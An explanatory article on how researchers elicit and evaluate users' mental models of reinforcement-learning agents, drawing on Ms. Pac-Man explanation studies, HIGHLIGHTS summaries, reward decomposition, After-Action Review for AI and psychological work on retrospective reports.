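# Users' mental models of reinforcement-learning agents: asking for them afterwards and testing whether trust fits the agent's ability

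## Reinforcement-learning agents and how they are explained to users

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called an agent learns by acting. After each action, the agent enters a new situation and receives a numerical reward, and it gradually changes its behaviour to collect more reward over time. Besides games, researchers have applied the method to traffic lights, heating systems and power grids. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) includes all three applications in its review of more than 250 papers.

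A reinforcement-learning agent's strategy is encoded in the weights of a neural network, so a person who has to supervise the agent, or decide whether to let it act at all, can only watch it and form some idea of what goals it pursues. Researchers call this idea the person's mental model. Since 2018, user studies have tested whether explanations make people's mental models more accurate, and whether people then trust an agent as much as its ability warrants. Several of these studies use the same arcade game from the early 1980s as a test bed.

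### The vocabulary, in one game

In Ms. Pac-Man, the player steers a figure through a maze and eats pills while ghosts give chase. Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021), in *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, list the scoring as 10 points for a normal pill, 50 for a power pill and 100 for a cherry that occasionally drifts through the maze. A power pill also briefly turns the ghosts blue, and the player can then eat them for 200, 400, 800 and 1,600 points in succession. The player loses a life when caught by a ghost in its ordinary colour.

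The *state* is the information the agent has when it chooses. For the Atari version of the game, Huber and colleagues gave their agents the last four screen images, shrunk to 84 by 84 grey pixels and stacked to show movement. The *actions* are the nine joystick positions, one for staying still, four for straight directions and four for diagonals. A *policy* is the rule that picks an action in each state. The *reward function* supplies the number that the agent learns to maximise, which in the simplest case is the rise in the game score since its last choice.

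That leaves the *Q-value*, on which most of the explanation methods rest. The Q-value of action a in state s estimates all the reward still to come if the agent takes a now and follows its policy afterwards:

Q(s, a) = expected value of (r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …)

Here r₁ is the reward for the action itself, r₂ the reward one step later, and so on. The discount factor γ is a number below 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a normal pill eaten at once counts for its full 10 points, while a 200-point ghost caught ten steps later counts for 200 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 70, which is still more than the pill.

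The agent learns by correcting these estimates. After each move, it adds the reward it has just received to the discounted value of the best action in the new state, then shifts its old estimate part of the way towards that sum. The game has too many possible screens for a table of Q-values, so a neural network (a deep Q-network) computes the Q-values from the pixels. After training, the agent takes the action with the highest Q-value.

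### Why the behaviour is hard to read

A single move by the agent makes sense only as part of a long strategy whose reward comes many moves later. If the agent turns away from a row of pills, for example, it may have learned badly, or it may be drawing the ghosts towards a power pill to earn the 3,000 points for eating four blue ghosts.

Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023) add in *GANterfactual-RL* that the reward function fixes the agent's goals only indirectly, and the strategy that emerges may surprise people even when it is the best one for that reward function. Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) encountered an example of this in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*. Their agent earned a reward of 1 for a normal pill, 5 for a power pill and between 20 and 160 for a blue ghost, but it concentrated on normal pills because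 the maze holds so many of them.

To test whether users understand an agent, researchers need to know its aim already, so they usually train several agents on different reward functions. Huber and colleagues trained three in their 2021 study. The regular agent learned from the ordinary game score, the power pill agent earned reward only for power pills, and the fear-ghosts agent learned from the game score but lost an extra 100 whenever a ghost caught it. After five million training steps each, the three played in visibly different ways. Stopping training early or hiding an object from the agent also produces contrasting agents, but they are weak or defective. Agents with different reward functions can all be competent, so a user has to work out each one's aim.

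The reward function alone is not enough to label an agent's strategy. *GANterfactual-RL* calls an agent trained on the default game score a "blue-ghost agent" because blue ghosts earn the most points. Septon and colleagues trained an agent on nearly the same rewards, but with a penalty for dying and a different network design. They labelled it a normal pill agent after examining its Q-values and actions over several full games. Checking the agent's behaviour first is safer because researchers later use the label as the correct answer when they score what users say.

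### Global and local explanations

A *global* explanation covers the agent's whole strategy, or how it tends to act across many situations, while a *local* explanation covers a single decision, such as why it moved left at a particular moment. Researchers also classify methods by when they make the agent interpretable. According to *TREX* (2026), intrinsic methods build agents that people can interpret by design, while post-hoc methods interpret a complex agent after training without changing it. Saulières finds no agreed taxonomy and adds a middle category for explanations of a particular sequence of moves. *BXRL* (2026) argues that the field has neglected another middle level, the recurring behaviours between a single action and a summary of the whole policy.

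Four kinds of explanation dominate the user studies with which mental-model research is concerned. One of them is global.

A **strategy summary** is a short set of clips, or sometimes still images, of the agent at work. The user sees what the agent does in a handful of situations and generalises to others. How well this works depends on which situations the summary includes. A viewer who sees a self-driving car only on an empty motorway learns almost nothing about how it will behave when another car cuts in.

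A **saliency map** is a local explanation that colours the parts of the screen that most affected the agent's choice. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017) describes making one by perturbing the image at every fifth pixel, recording how much the network's output changes, and laying the scores over the game screen as colour. Huber and colleagues (2021) instead started from the network's output for the chosen action and worked back layer by layer to the pixels, crediting each neuron according to its contribution. Their participants saw the result as green highlighting.

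Such a map marks a ghost as relevant without showing whether it attracts or repels the agent. In *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, Huber, Limmer and André (2021) point to a deeper ambiguity: the network's outputs mix the value of being in a state with the value of each action there. A bright ghost may therefore mean that the situation is bad whatever the agent does, or that the ghost is why the agent went left. When they tested their own maps by scrambling the network one layer at a time, they found that the maps depended on what the network had learned, but not enough on its last layers to distinguish properly between actions.

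**Reward decomposition** splits a Q-value into named parts. The designer divides the reward function into types, the agent learns a separate Q-value for each type, and the overall Q-value is their sum:

Q(s, a) = Σ Q_c(s, a), summed over the reward types c

Septon and colleagues divided the reward in Ms. Pac-Man into four types. In an invented example using those types, the agent expects 12 from normal pills, 5 from power pills, 30 from blue ghosts and −8 from dying if it goes left, 39 in all. If it goes right, it expects 25, 5, 0 and −1, 29 in all. The totals show only that the agent prefers left. Separate bars for each type show that it prefers left because of the ghosts, despite a higher risk of death. Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, described the bars to laypeople as "the AI's prediction for the score it will receive in the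 future", and saliency maps as "like where the eyeballs of the AI fall".

Reward decomposition is intrinsic because the bars show the numbers the agent uses to choose its actions. A post-hoc saliency map may misrepresent those numbers. However, designers must build the decomposition into the agent before training, with reward types that are meaningful to users, so the method cannot explain an existing agent that was built without them.

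A **counterfactual state** is a minimally changed state in which the agent would have acted differently. *GANterfactual-RL* gives an example from the game in which the agent does not take the shortest path to a pill in the top right corner. A viewer cannot tell whether the agent is avoiding a nearby ghost or has failed to find the path. In an altered image without the ghost, the agent takes the short path, which shows that it was avoiding the ghost.

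Counterfactual states are hard to produce. Huber and colleagues treated the task as a kind of image translation. They sorted game screens by the action the agent takes in them, then trained a network to redraw a "go left" screen as a "go right" screen while changing as little as possible. The three Ms. Pac-Man agents took the intended action on 46 to 59 per cent of the redrawn screens, compared with 20 to 28 per cent using the previous method. Roughly half the new images therefore still failed to produce the intended action.

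Research is unevenly spread across the four kinds of explanation. Saulières counts 32 papers on saliency maps, 13 on summaries made of clips, eight on reward decomposition and five on counterfactual states. Of 238 papers in the field, only 55 compare their method with another way of explaining agents.

Local explanations also cannot be used entirely on their own, because someone has to choose which moments to explain, and that choice already shapes the user's picture of the agent's whole strategy. For this reason, Huber and colleagues did not include a "local only" group in their 2021 study and instead compared ways of choosing the moments.

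### How HIGHLIGHTS chooses what to show

The standard method for choosing them comes from Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, and *From Actions to Words* (2025) still uses it as the baseline in its user study. The idea is that a state is important if the choice of action there makes a large difference. Which turn to take in a city matters little if every route takes about as long; missing a motorway exit can cost half an hour. HIGHLIGHTS measures the difference with the agent's own Q-values:

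I(s) = highest Q-value in s − lowest Q-value in s

The algorithm runs the agent through a number of games (50 in the original experiments) and computes I(s) at every step. The summary holds five clips. Once it is full, a new state replaces the least important one in the summary only if the new state is more important. Each clip shows 40 states, ten of them after the important one, so that viewers see what led up to it and what followed. After picking a state, the algorithm ignores the next 50 to keep clips from overlapping. People who watched these clips chose the better of two agents more often than people who watched random clips.

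An earlier survey, also titled *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022), observes that the measure tends to pick out extreme behaviour, in states where the agent could do very badly. The measure also relies on the agent's own judgement, and Amir and Amir warn that a poor agent may miss moments a person would consider important.

They gave another warning, which soon proved relevant: the formula may stop making sense when an agent has many actions to choose from. Their version of the game allowed at most four moves. The Atari version has nine, and some overlap, since "left" and "up-left" often do the same thing. When Huber and colleagues (2021) counted their agents' choices, two of the three clearly shunned certain actions. An agent that hardly ever tries an action learns little about it, and its Q-value can end up arbitrarily low. The lowest Q-value then carries no information,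 so they replaced it:

I(s) = highest Q-value in s − second-highest Q-value in s

Two states with invented Q-values show the effect. In state A, a ghost is closing in and only the left-hand passage is safe. In state B, the agent is at a quiet junction where every direction is about equally good, but it has almost never tried "up-right".

| | Left | Right | Up | Up-right | Highest − lowest | Highest − second highest |
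|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State A | 120 | 40 | 45 | 42 | 80 | 75 |
| State B | 100 | 98 | 97 | −60 | 160 | 2 |

The original formula gives the quiet junction twice the score of the escape. The later formula scores the escape far higher, which matches how a human viewer would rank them. The rankings differ only because the value of "up-right" at the junction is badly estimated. That action does the same as "up" or "right", so its value should be near 97, and the original formula would then give state B a score of 3.

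The later formula has its own weakness when two actions have the same effect. If state A also had an "up-left" action that did the same as "left", and the agent had correctly learned its value as 119, the gap between the best and second-best actions would fall to 1. The escape would then drop out of the summary, although going the wrong way would still be a disaster. The formula works in Ms. Pac-Man because the agents tend to neglect the duplicate actions, which Septon and colleagues report always had low Q-values. They kept the original formula for their other test bed, a driving simulation with five distinct actions.

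Either formula can fill a summary with near-copies of one important scene. Amir and Amir's second algorithm, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, compares each new state with the most similar state in the summary, and replaces that state only if the new one is more important. Suppose a full summary contains a ghost encounter with importance 100 and a power-pill scene with importance 20, and an almost identical ghost encounter turns up with importance 90. Plain HIGHLIGHTS replaces the power-pill scene with the new encounter, because 90 is higher than 20. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV compares the new encounter with the earlier one and rejects it, because 90 is lower than 100.

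Huber and colleagues adapted the rule to recorded play. They stored 10,000 steps per agent and went through the states from most to least important, skipping any that was too close to a state already in the summary or in the footage around it. They set the cut-off at the 3rd percentile of the distances between 1,000 randomly chosen states, which left no obvious duplicates. Because the distance is computed from raw pixels, the same manoeuvre in opposite corners of the maze can count as two different scenes.

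## What a mental model of an agent is

A mental model of an agent is the set of beliefs a person uses to predict what it will do. After watching five clips of an agent playing Ms. Pac-Man, for example, a viewer might believe that it chases blue ghosts and ignores cherries. Psychologists were using the term decades before anyone trained a neural network to play the game.

Researchers have not all meant the same thing by "mental model". Two books called *Mental Models* came out in 1983. According to Anderson, Howe and Tolmie, the one by the psychologist Philip Johnson-Laird treats the subject in general terms, while a collection edited by Dedre Gentner and Albert Stevens covers specific cases such as heat, electricity and falling objects. For Johnson-Laird's school, a mental model is a simulation the mind builds while reasoning. *What are mental models?*, an introduction to this theory, compares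 a mental model to a stick figure, which keeps the overall structure of a body but leaves out the fingers. A viewer who wonders whether Ms. Pac-Man will reach a power pill before the ghost does might picture only a corridor, a pill and two moving figures.

The other book opens with a chapter by Norman, *Some Observations on Mental Models*, which uses the term in a sense closer to what researchers on agents mean. Norman was interested in the understanding of a device that people build up by using it, and distinguished four things. The *target system* is the device, here the trained network. A *conceptual model* is an accurate and complete account that an engineer or teacher devises, such as a description of how the network computes its Q-values. The *mental model* is what the user believes about the device. The fourth is the researcher's picture of that mental model, which Norman calls "a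 model of a model" and which is all that a user study produces.

Norman watched experienced people solve arithmetic problems on pocket calculators and found their understanding patchy. They mixed up the features of different machines, and they pressed the CLEAR button several times to be safe, even on calculators that did not need clearing. Norman concluded that mental models are incomplete, unstable and partly superstitious, and that people have trouble "running" them to work out what a device will do. But the models do not have to be accurate as long as they work. One calculator did need two presses of CLEAR, so pressing it several times was safe on every machine, and users did not have to remember which one needed the extra press.

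Rouse and Morris (1985), in *On Looking into the Black Box*, define mental models as what lets people describe a system's purpose and form, explain how it works and what it is doing, and predict what it will do. They admit that this makes "mental model" nearly a synonym for knowledge. The US National Research Council's report *Mental Models in Human-Computer Interaction* (1987) uses the term more narrowly, distinguishing knowing how a system works from having memorised which buttons to press. It cites an experiment in which Halasz and Moran taught some students step-by-step procedures for a calculator and explained its internal registers and stacks to others. Both groups did equally well on standard calculations, but the second did better on unfamiliar ones.

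The same distinction applies to agents. A viewer who remembers that the agent turned left at a certain corner can predict only what it will do there, but one who believes it turned left to get a power pill can also predict what it will do when the pill is somewhere else.

Research on explaining AI has mostly used a loose definition of a mental model. *Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) defines it as "basically a user's understanding of the AI system".

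### What it is not

A mental model is different from a *user model*, a term Hoffman and colleagues use only for the computer's representation of the person, such as a tutoring program's record of what a pupil has and has not understood.

A mental model also differs from satisfaction, which they define as the degree to which users *feel* that they understand the system. People tend to overestimate how well they understand complex systems, so a user can be very satisfied with an explanation and still misunderstand the agent.

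*How to Answer Why* (Schrills and Franke, 2020) lists three ways in which a user's model can differ from the agent's actual workings. It can lack something relevant, include something irrelevant, or connect the right things wrongly. In Ms. Pac-Man, a user might not know that the agent loses reward when it dies, might think that it reacts to the game's sounds, or might realise that blue ghosts matter to it but think that it runs away from them. Schrills and Franke also point out that researchers cannot always compare the user's model with the system's workings, because they may be unable to extract those workings or put them in a form that people can follow. Even the designers of a deep Q-network, for example, have to study its play to learn its strategy.

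### What a model of a trained agent can contain

A user's beliefs about a reinforcement-learning agent can concern four things, and the user may be right about one and wrong about another.

One part of a mental model is what the user believes about the information the agent uses. Huber and colleagues' agents received only the last four screens, in grey, so they couldn't see colour, hear sound or remember anything earlier. A user who thinks the agent remembers being trapped in a corner a minute ago is wrong, though the same belief would be reasonable about a human player.

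A mental model also includes what the agent pursues. The agent's reward function and its behaviour can imply different goals. For example, the normal pill agent of Septon and colleagues has rewards that fit "it wants blue ghosts" but plays in a way that fits "it wants normal pills".

Users may also have beliefs about how the agent chooses its moves. The agent only compares Q-values, and long-term consequences affect its choice only through those values. Many people would probably imagine it planning a route several moves ahead instead.

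Finally, a mental model includes the user's beliefs about where the agent fails. This is perhaps the most useful part for anyone who has to decide when to take over. What counts as a failure depends on the standard the user applies. If the power pill agent leaves blue ghosts alone, it scores poorly in the game but loses no reward under its own reward function, so a user who sees only incompetence has misunderstood what the agent was trained to do.

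### What makes one good

Hoffman and colleagues name four criteria for a good mental model: correctness, comprehensiveness, coherence and usefulness. They do not spell out what each one requires, but examples from the game make it fairly clear. "It goes for power pills" is *correct* for the power pill agent but hardly *comprehensive*, since it leaves out what the agent does when a ghost blocks the way. A user who believes both that the agent ignores ghosts and that it makes detours to avoid them does not have a *coherent* model. A *useful* model helps with whatever the user needs to do, such as choosing between two agents or spotting when one is about to lose a life.

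The criteria can conflict. Norman's calculator users had a rule that was useful but incorrect for most of the machines. A complete and correct account of a neural network's weights would not help anyone watching the game. A study that reports "better mental models" therefore has to specify which criterion it measured and for which of the agent's properties.

### From explanation to trust, as a hypothesis

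Researchers care about mental models largely because they expect good ones to have good effects. Hoffman and colleagues set out this expectation as a causal chain, which comes to four premises:

1. A good explanation satisfies the user who receives it.
2. An explanation that is both good and satisfying helps the user to develop a good mental model.
3. A good mental model leads the user to trust the system appropriately, that is, as far as its abilities warrant.
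4. A good mental model also leads the user to perform better with the system.

They propose the chain "by hypothesis", and any of its premises could be false while the rest are true. In discussing the first premise, they distinguish the goodness of an explanation, which independent judges can assess in advance, from satisfaction, which only its users can report. In a small trial, eight volunteers rated explanations of everyday technology such as cruise control. The good explanations averaged 42.75 on the satisfaction scale, and deliberately bad ones, with irrelevant details and some false statements, averaged 30. The gap was large, but with so few people it fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

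A weak point of the second premise is that a satisfied user may stop asking questions. Hoffman and colleagues themselves warn that explanations can suppress curiosity and reinforce a flawed mental model, for instance by overwhelming people with detail. The third premise needs to be tested in experiments on trust.

The calculator experiment is encouraging for the fourth, at least for unfamiliar problems. Borgman (1985), in *The user's mental model of an information retrieval system*, found a weaker effect of the same kind after teaching students to search an online library catalogue, some by analogy with a card catalogue and others by procedures alone. The students taught by analogy did no better on simple searches. They did better on complex ones, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.08).

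### Skill without words

Good performance does not necessarily mean that a person has a good mental model, even if a good model produces good performance. *On the Relationship between Task Performance and Associated Verbalizable Knowledge* (Berry and Broadbent, 1984) gives strong evidence for this. In three experiments, people learned to control computer-simulated systems, one of them a sugar factory, and then answered written questions about them. Practice improved their control but not their answers. Verbal instruction alone improved only their answers, but it also improved control when participants had to talk aloud as they worked. Talking aloud without instruction had no effect.

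The effect of practice is compatible with the fourth premise, which claims only that understanding helps performance, not that performance requires it. The effect of instruction is harder to reconcile with the premise, because the instructed participants scored higher on the questionnaire about the system but ran it no better. Hoffman and colleagues cite Berry and Broadbent's warning that an operator can perform well with a limited or even incorrect understanding. They still suggest that if performance and the quality of mental models correlate in a first group of participants, later studies could measure performance alone.

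The practice result may simply arise because someone who controls a factory well keeps it near its target, and so rarely sees what it does elsewhere. A questionnaire about the whole system would then make a skilled operator look ignorant. Dienes and Berry (1997) describe the typical finding as people learning to reach and hold a target without being able to "freely describe" how to make the decisions. This wording leaves open how much people could say in answer to more specific questions.

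Eight of the 28 students with usable results in Borgman's study could not describe the catalogue in terms of any model. Six of those eight were among the 14 who had learned from the card-catalogue analogy, so the training that supplied a model did not make students better at describing one. How well students described the system was also unrelated to how well they searched. Borgman concluded that describing a model shows that a person has one, but that failing to describe one does not show that they lack it. The interviews may only have measured how good students were at describing things.

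These results do not transfer directly to someone who watches an agent. Borgman's students and Berry and Broadbent's operators used a system themselves and got feedback on every move. A viewer of clips has no skill at controlling the system, so any knowledge the viewer can't put into words is more likely to show in predictions of what the agent will do. Much of the knowledge about a maze is also spatial, and Rouse and Morris warn that putting a mental picture into words can distort it badly. They cite air traffic controllers who struggled to describe their "picture" of the traffic they were managing.

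The opposite mismatch is also possible. Hoffman and colleagues report, from a 2002 study by St-Cyr and Burns, that users who drew an adequate diagram of a system were not better at predicting it. Norman's remark about "running" a model suggests why. A user may correctly draw that power pills turn ghosts blue, that blue ghosts are worth points and that other ghosts kill. But to predict the agent's next move when a ghost is three steps away and a power pill is four, the user has to weigh those facts against each other as the agent would, which the diagram doesn't show how to do.

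### Fear, desire and correct predictions

Suppose a user says that the agent is afraid of ghosts and loves power pills, and then predicts nearly all its moves correctly. Does the user have a good mental model of the agent?

*Mental Models in Human-Computer Interaction* offers two useful terms. A *surrogate* reproduces what a system does but need not work the same way inside. A *metaphor* compares the system with something familiar, as when people learning a word processor think of it as a typewriter. The typewriter metaphor makes the letter keys easy to learn but causes errors with the backspace and return keys, which work differently on a word processor.

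Fear is a metaphor of this sort. It suits the fear-ghosts agent quite well, since the agent receives an extra penalty for getting caught, and the researchers used it in naming the agent. The metaphor correctly describes what the agent avoids but not how it chooses, and the error should show wherever a frightened animal and a reward-maximiser would behave differently. For example, a frightened animal might stay away from the place where a ghost nearly caught it. The agent's memory holds only four images, so a narrow escape cannot make it avoid that place later. A user who took the metaphor literally would predict this behaviour wrongly, however many correct predictions they had made on ordinary screens.

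So the user's model is useful, and correct about the agent's aims, but the predictions do not show that it is correct about anything else. Similarly, Schrills and Franke note that a count of correct predictions does not show which mistaken belief caused the wrong ones. To find out whether a user takes "fear" literally, a researcher has to ask, or choose screens on which the literal reading leads to a different prediction.

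### One model or several

Rouse and Morris doubt the assumption behind all this, that the user has a single model which descriptions, diagrams and predictions each reveal in part. They think a mental model probably does not exist as a fixed entity with a single form, and that people who use a system in several ways are likely to develop several models of it. Borgman found signs of this. Students could often explain their searches in terms of the system's operation, but could not describe the same operations when asked how the system worked. No student had the reverse problem. Borgman suggests, following Halasz, that people may first build a model for solving problems and only later, with practice, one for explaining.

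*Mental Models in Human-Computer Interaction* asks whether people have mental models at all. Most of the evidence in 1987 came from people's own reports, which may be rationalisations. Johnson-Laird's view suggests a middle position, in which people keep some knowledge of the agent and build a model from it whenever a question requires one. Different questions would then produce different models that have much in common.

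The evidence fits this middle position better than it fits a single stored model. Hoffman and colleagues cite research in which different methods of eliciting people's mental models converged, so the answers are at least partly related. But they also recommend using more than one method in any study, and Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019), in *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, favour combining predictions with interviews afterwards. If a user describes an agent well but predicts it badly, both measurements may be correct. The user may know the agent's goal but be unable to work out how it will pursue that goal on a particular screen.

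## Asking users to describe an agent afterwards

The simplest way to find out what people believe about an agent is to show them how it plays and ask them to describe it. Researchers call this a retrospection task. Hoffman and colleagues use "retrospection" slightly differently, to mean people describing their own reasoning after a task. For example, a technician who has just diagnosed a fault might talk through the steps, perhaps while watching a recording of the work. Huber and colleagues adapted the method in 2021 by asking participants to describe the agent's strategy. Participants explained their own reasoning only when justifying their answers.

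Psychologists have serious doubts about retrospective reports, but most of these doubts concern memory and self-observation. They therefore apply more to the technician, who has to remember thoughts that nobody else could observe, than to someone describing an agent. Anyone can watch the agent's behaviour, and the video is often still on the page during the description, so memory plays little part.

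### The prompts in the Ms. Pac-Man study

Huber and colleagues recruited 133 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. The participants read the rules of the game, played it and took a quiz, then read about the videos and took another quiz. They could continue only once they had every answer right. They then saw the three agents in random order and did the following for each:

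1. They watched a summary of five clips, with a second of black screen between clips. A black mask hid the game score, and participants could pause whenever they liked.
2. They answered the prompt "Please describe the strategy of the AI agent" in their own words.
3. They chose up to three objects that they thought mattered most to the strategy, from a list of six: Pac-Man, power pills, normal pills, ghosts, blue ghosts and cherries.
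4. They rated their confidence in that choice on a seven-point scale.
5. They explained in writing how they had reached their answers.

Participants saw little of the agent's play. Each clip showed the chosen state and the ten states on either side of it. At four frames per state and 30 frames per second, a whole summary lasts about 14 seconds.

The researchers recorded whether people pressed play, how often they paused and how long they stayed on each page, and excluded those who had watched too few videos. This check matters because anyone who knows the game's rules can write "it eats pills and avoids ghosts" without watching the videos.

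Steps 2 and 3 reveal different parts of a mental model. Choosing objects takes seconds and is easy to score, but a participant who ticks "ghosts" may believe that the agent runs from them or that it hunts them. Schrills and Franke group elicitation methods by whether they collect only the elements of a user's model, the elements and the links between them, or the direction of those links as well. The object list collects only elements, so it cannot show whether a user who picks the right objects misunderstands how they are linked.

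The free description can show this, because participants have to explain how the agent uses the objects. Huber and colleagues suggest in a later summary of their study that this makes the description the harder of the two tasks. They also suspect that people chose "Pac-Man" from the list because the figure matters to them as players, without realising that the agent relies on Pac-Man's position as information.

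### Adding cues

Participants who are asked for "the strategy" have to decide for themselves what to include. Hoffman and colleagues recommend giving them more support through *cued retrospection*, in which the researcher asks specific questions straight after the task. One sample question is about the system's "major components or steps", and another is whether the user can imagine situations that might lead to "error conditions, wrong answers, or bad decisions".

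Huber and colleagues did not ask about errors, so a participant could describe the fear-ghosts agent accurately without mentioning when a ghost would catch it, which is what a supervisor would most need to know. A suitable question for the game might be "When would this agent lose a life that a careful player would keep?"

The wording of a cue affects which kind of understanding it brings out. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone pairing a phone with a wireless speaker who asks "How does this work?" That person wants instructions, not an explanation of short-range radio waves. If researchers ask how an agent works, some users will describe what it does ("it heads for the nearest power pill") and others will try to describe how it chooses. Asking for the agent's strategy mostly produces descriptions of what it does. To find out whether users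 imagine the agent planning a route, researchers probably have to ask about planning directly, which may suggest the idea to users.

### Other ways of bringing out a mental model

Hoffman and colleagues list about a dozen elicitation methods. The table compares the main ones, largely following their assessment.

| Method | What the user does | What it reveals | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking aloud | Talks while doing the task | Reasoning as it happens, in detail | Transcripts take long to analyse |
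| Retrospection | Describes afterwards | A rich account or a quick impression | Users may overrate their understanding |
| Structured interview | Answers prepared questions | The parts of the model the researcher asks about | Depends on the interviewer's skill |
| Teach-back | Explains the system in their own words | How the user puts the parts together | Explaining may change the user's understanding |
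| Prediction | Says what the system will do in a test case | Expectations about particular cases | Researchers need good reasons for their choice of cases |
| Diagramming | Draws concepts and the links between them | A thorough picture, including causes | Takes time |
| Card sorting | Groups concepts by similarity | Which concepts the user sees as related | Says little about events or processes |
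| ShadowBox Lite | Criticises a given explanation, then sees an expert's criticisms | A quick view of agreements and doubts | May leave much of the model unexpressed |

Some of these methods suit agents better than others. Thinking aloud works for a slow game that users can pause, but hardly for 14 seconds of an arcade game. Card sorting could show that a user associates power pills with blue ghosts, but not whether the user knows that the pill has to come first. A diagram could show that too. Prediction suits agents well because users' answers can be checked against the agent's actual move, though Hoffman and colleagues want users to also rate their confidence and give a reason.

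ShadowBox Lite is the least familiar method. In Hoffman and colleagues' example, the user reads an explanation of how a car's cruise control works, notes what is good and bad about it (perhaps that it is too technical), and then compares these notes with an expert's. For the power pill agent, the explanation could be "It collects power pills so that it can eat the ghosts." A user who has understood the agent should accept the first half and reject the second, because this agent earns nothing for eating ghosts. Users don't have to compose their own account, but they comment only on what the explanation mentions.

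Schrills and Franke also propose having users build if-then rules from a list. Their example is a mock medical program that diagnoses diabetes. After seeing some of its decisions, users might choose "blood glucose above a certain level" and "fatigue" as conditions, then say whether the two together make the diagnosis more or less likely. In the game, the conditions might be a ghost nearby and a power pill within reach. Such rules are easy to score and show which way users think the conditions affect the outcome. However, Schrills and Franke planned to test the method on a program whose rules they had written, not on a trained neural network.

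### After-Action Review for AI

Several of these methods can be combined in one session. In the mid-1970s the US Army devised the after-action review, in which soldiers discuss, in a structured way, what was supposed to happen in an exercise, what did happen and why. Medical teams and fire crews have since adopted it. In *Keeping It "Organized and Logical"*, Mai, Khanna and colleagues (2020) adapted it for one person assessing an agent and called it After-Action Review for AI (AAR/AI).

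They tested it on a simplified version of the strategy game StarCraft II. Two players build up armies along two lanes, and each tries to destroy one of the other's two bases. The agent chose what to build by searching through possible moves and countermoves, and looked two rounds ahead. AAR/AI has seven steps:

1. A facilitator explains the game and how the assessment will work.
2. The facilitator explains the agent's objectives.
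3. The assessor answers "What do you think should happen in the next three rounds?"
4. The assessor watches the three rounds and describes what happened.
5. The assessor says why it happened and writes down anything good, bad or interesting on an index card. The facilitator then shows a diagram of the agent's search, and the assessor thinks aloud about why the agent acted as it did.
6. The assessor answers "Would you allow the AI to make these decisions on your behalf?" and suggests improvements.
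7. After the last round, the assessor fills in a questionnaire.

The assessors repeated steps 3 to 6 at every third of the game's 22 decision points and at the last one, eight times in all. The 11 assessors were students who knew strategy games but had never taken a class in AI. A session took a little under two hours, including about 50 minutes for the repeated steps. In the Ms. Pac-Man study, by comparison, participants wrote one description per agent after seeing a few seconds of play.

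The researchers sorted what the students said into categories and found that the answers depended strongly on the question. They assigned 750 codes to the answers in the loop. Before the students watched the rounds, 71 of 122 codes were for what could happen. When the facilitator asked for improvements, 56 of 114 were for how to achieve something. Of the 107 codes for why the agent did something, 87 came from the two "why" questions. Only five of the 750 were for why the agent did *not* do something, which none of the questions asked about. A single request for "the strategy" would probably miss much of what people could say about an agent.

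The loop also showed that several students were sure the agent was following a long-term plan, and one described "a whole game plan from the beginning". The researchers could recognise this as a mistake because they knew that the agent looked only two rounds ahead and so could not have such a plan.

Most of the students said the structure kept their thinking organised, though some found the questions repetitive. One said the process had not helped, because experience with such games was enough to understand the agent. Mai and colleagues also report that every student at some point reached the fifth of six levels on a standard scale of learning, at which a person can evaluate something and justify the verdict. But the questions in step 6 call for an evaluation, so students who answered them were likely to reach this level. The study had no group that assessed the agent without AAR/AI, so it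 cannot show whether the method makes people's mental models more accurate.

### Can people report their own reasons?

The best-known attack on retrospective reports is *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977), which argues that people often cannot observe what made them choose or judge as they did. In one of its studies, 52 passers-by in a shop picked the best of four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it had influenced them when the interviewer suggested it.

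Nisbett and Wilson think that people who give such reasons are judging which causes would be plausible, even if it feels like looking inward. An experiment by Nisbett and Bellows supports this. Participants read a job application in which the researchers had varied five details, such as whether the applicant had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. The participants then rated the applicant on four qualities and said how much each detail had influenced them. Other people, who never saw the application, guessed how such details would influence a reader. The average reports and the average guesses were very similar, with correlations between 0.77 and 0.99 for the four ratings.

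For ratings of intelligence, where people widely share ideas about what should count, the readers' reports correlated at 0.94 with the actual influence of the details, and the outsiders' guesses correlated at 0.98. The readers' reports were much less accurate for the other qualities. Each correlation uses averages for only five details, so some individual readers may have known what influenced them, but as a group they showed no sign of knowing more than the outsiders.

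This objection has little force against descriptions of an agent, because nobody expects viewers to have privileged access to the agent's Q-values. However, viewers may still fall back on describing what any sensible player of Ms. Pac-Man would do. They could safely guess "It avoids ghosts" before the video starts, and for the fear-ghosts agent they would be correct. Researchers could measure this with Nisbett and Wilson's comparison, by asking people who know only the rules to guess the agent's strategy. If the guesses are as accurate as the viewers' descriptions, the viewers have learned little from the video.

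The objection applies fully when participants justify their answers, because they are then reporting on themselves. Huber and colleagues noticed that participants who saw saliency maps seldom mentioned them in their justifications, and suggest that this may partly explain why the maps helped so little. But the people who chose stockings did not mention position either, although it clearly influenced them. That participants seldom mentioned the maps is therefore weak evidence that they ignored them. Huber and colleagues also compared the answers of people who did and did not see the maps, which is a better test of whether the maps had any influence.

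Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge limits to their evidence. They chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, and some people may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. They also accept that their studies do not show that people could never report such influences accurately, for instance if someone interrupted them during a decision and told them to pay attention to their thinking.

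### When a report can be trusted

Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, reply that the accuracy of a report depends on what the researcher asks and when. In their model, people can report what they are attending to while it is still in short-term memory. Soon afterwards, they can often retrieve it if the question is specific enough. If they never attended to something, they cannot retrieve it, so they infer an answer when pressed for one.

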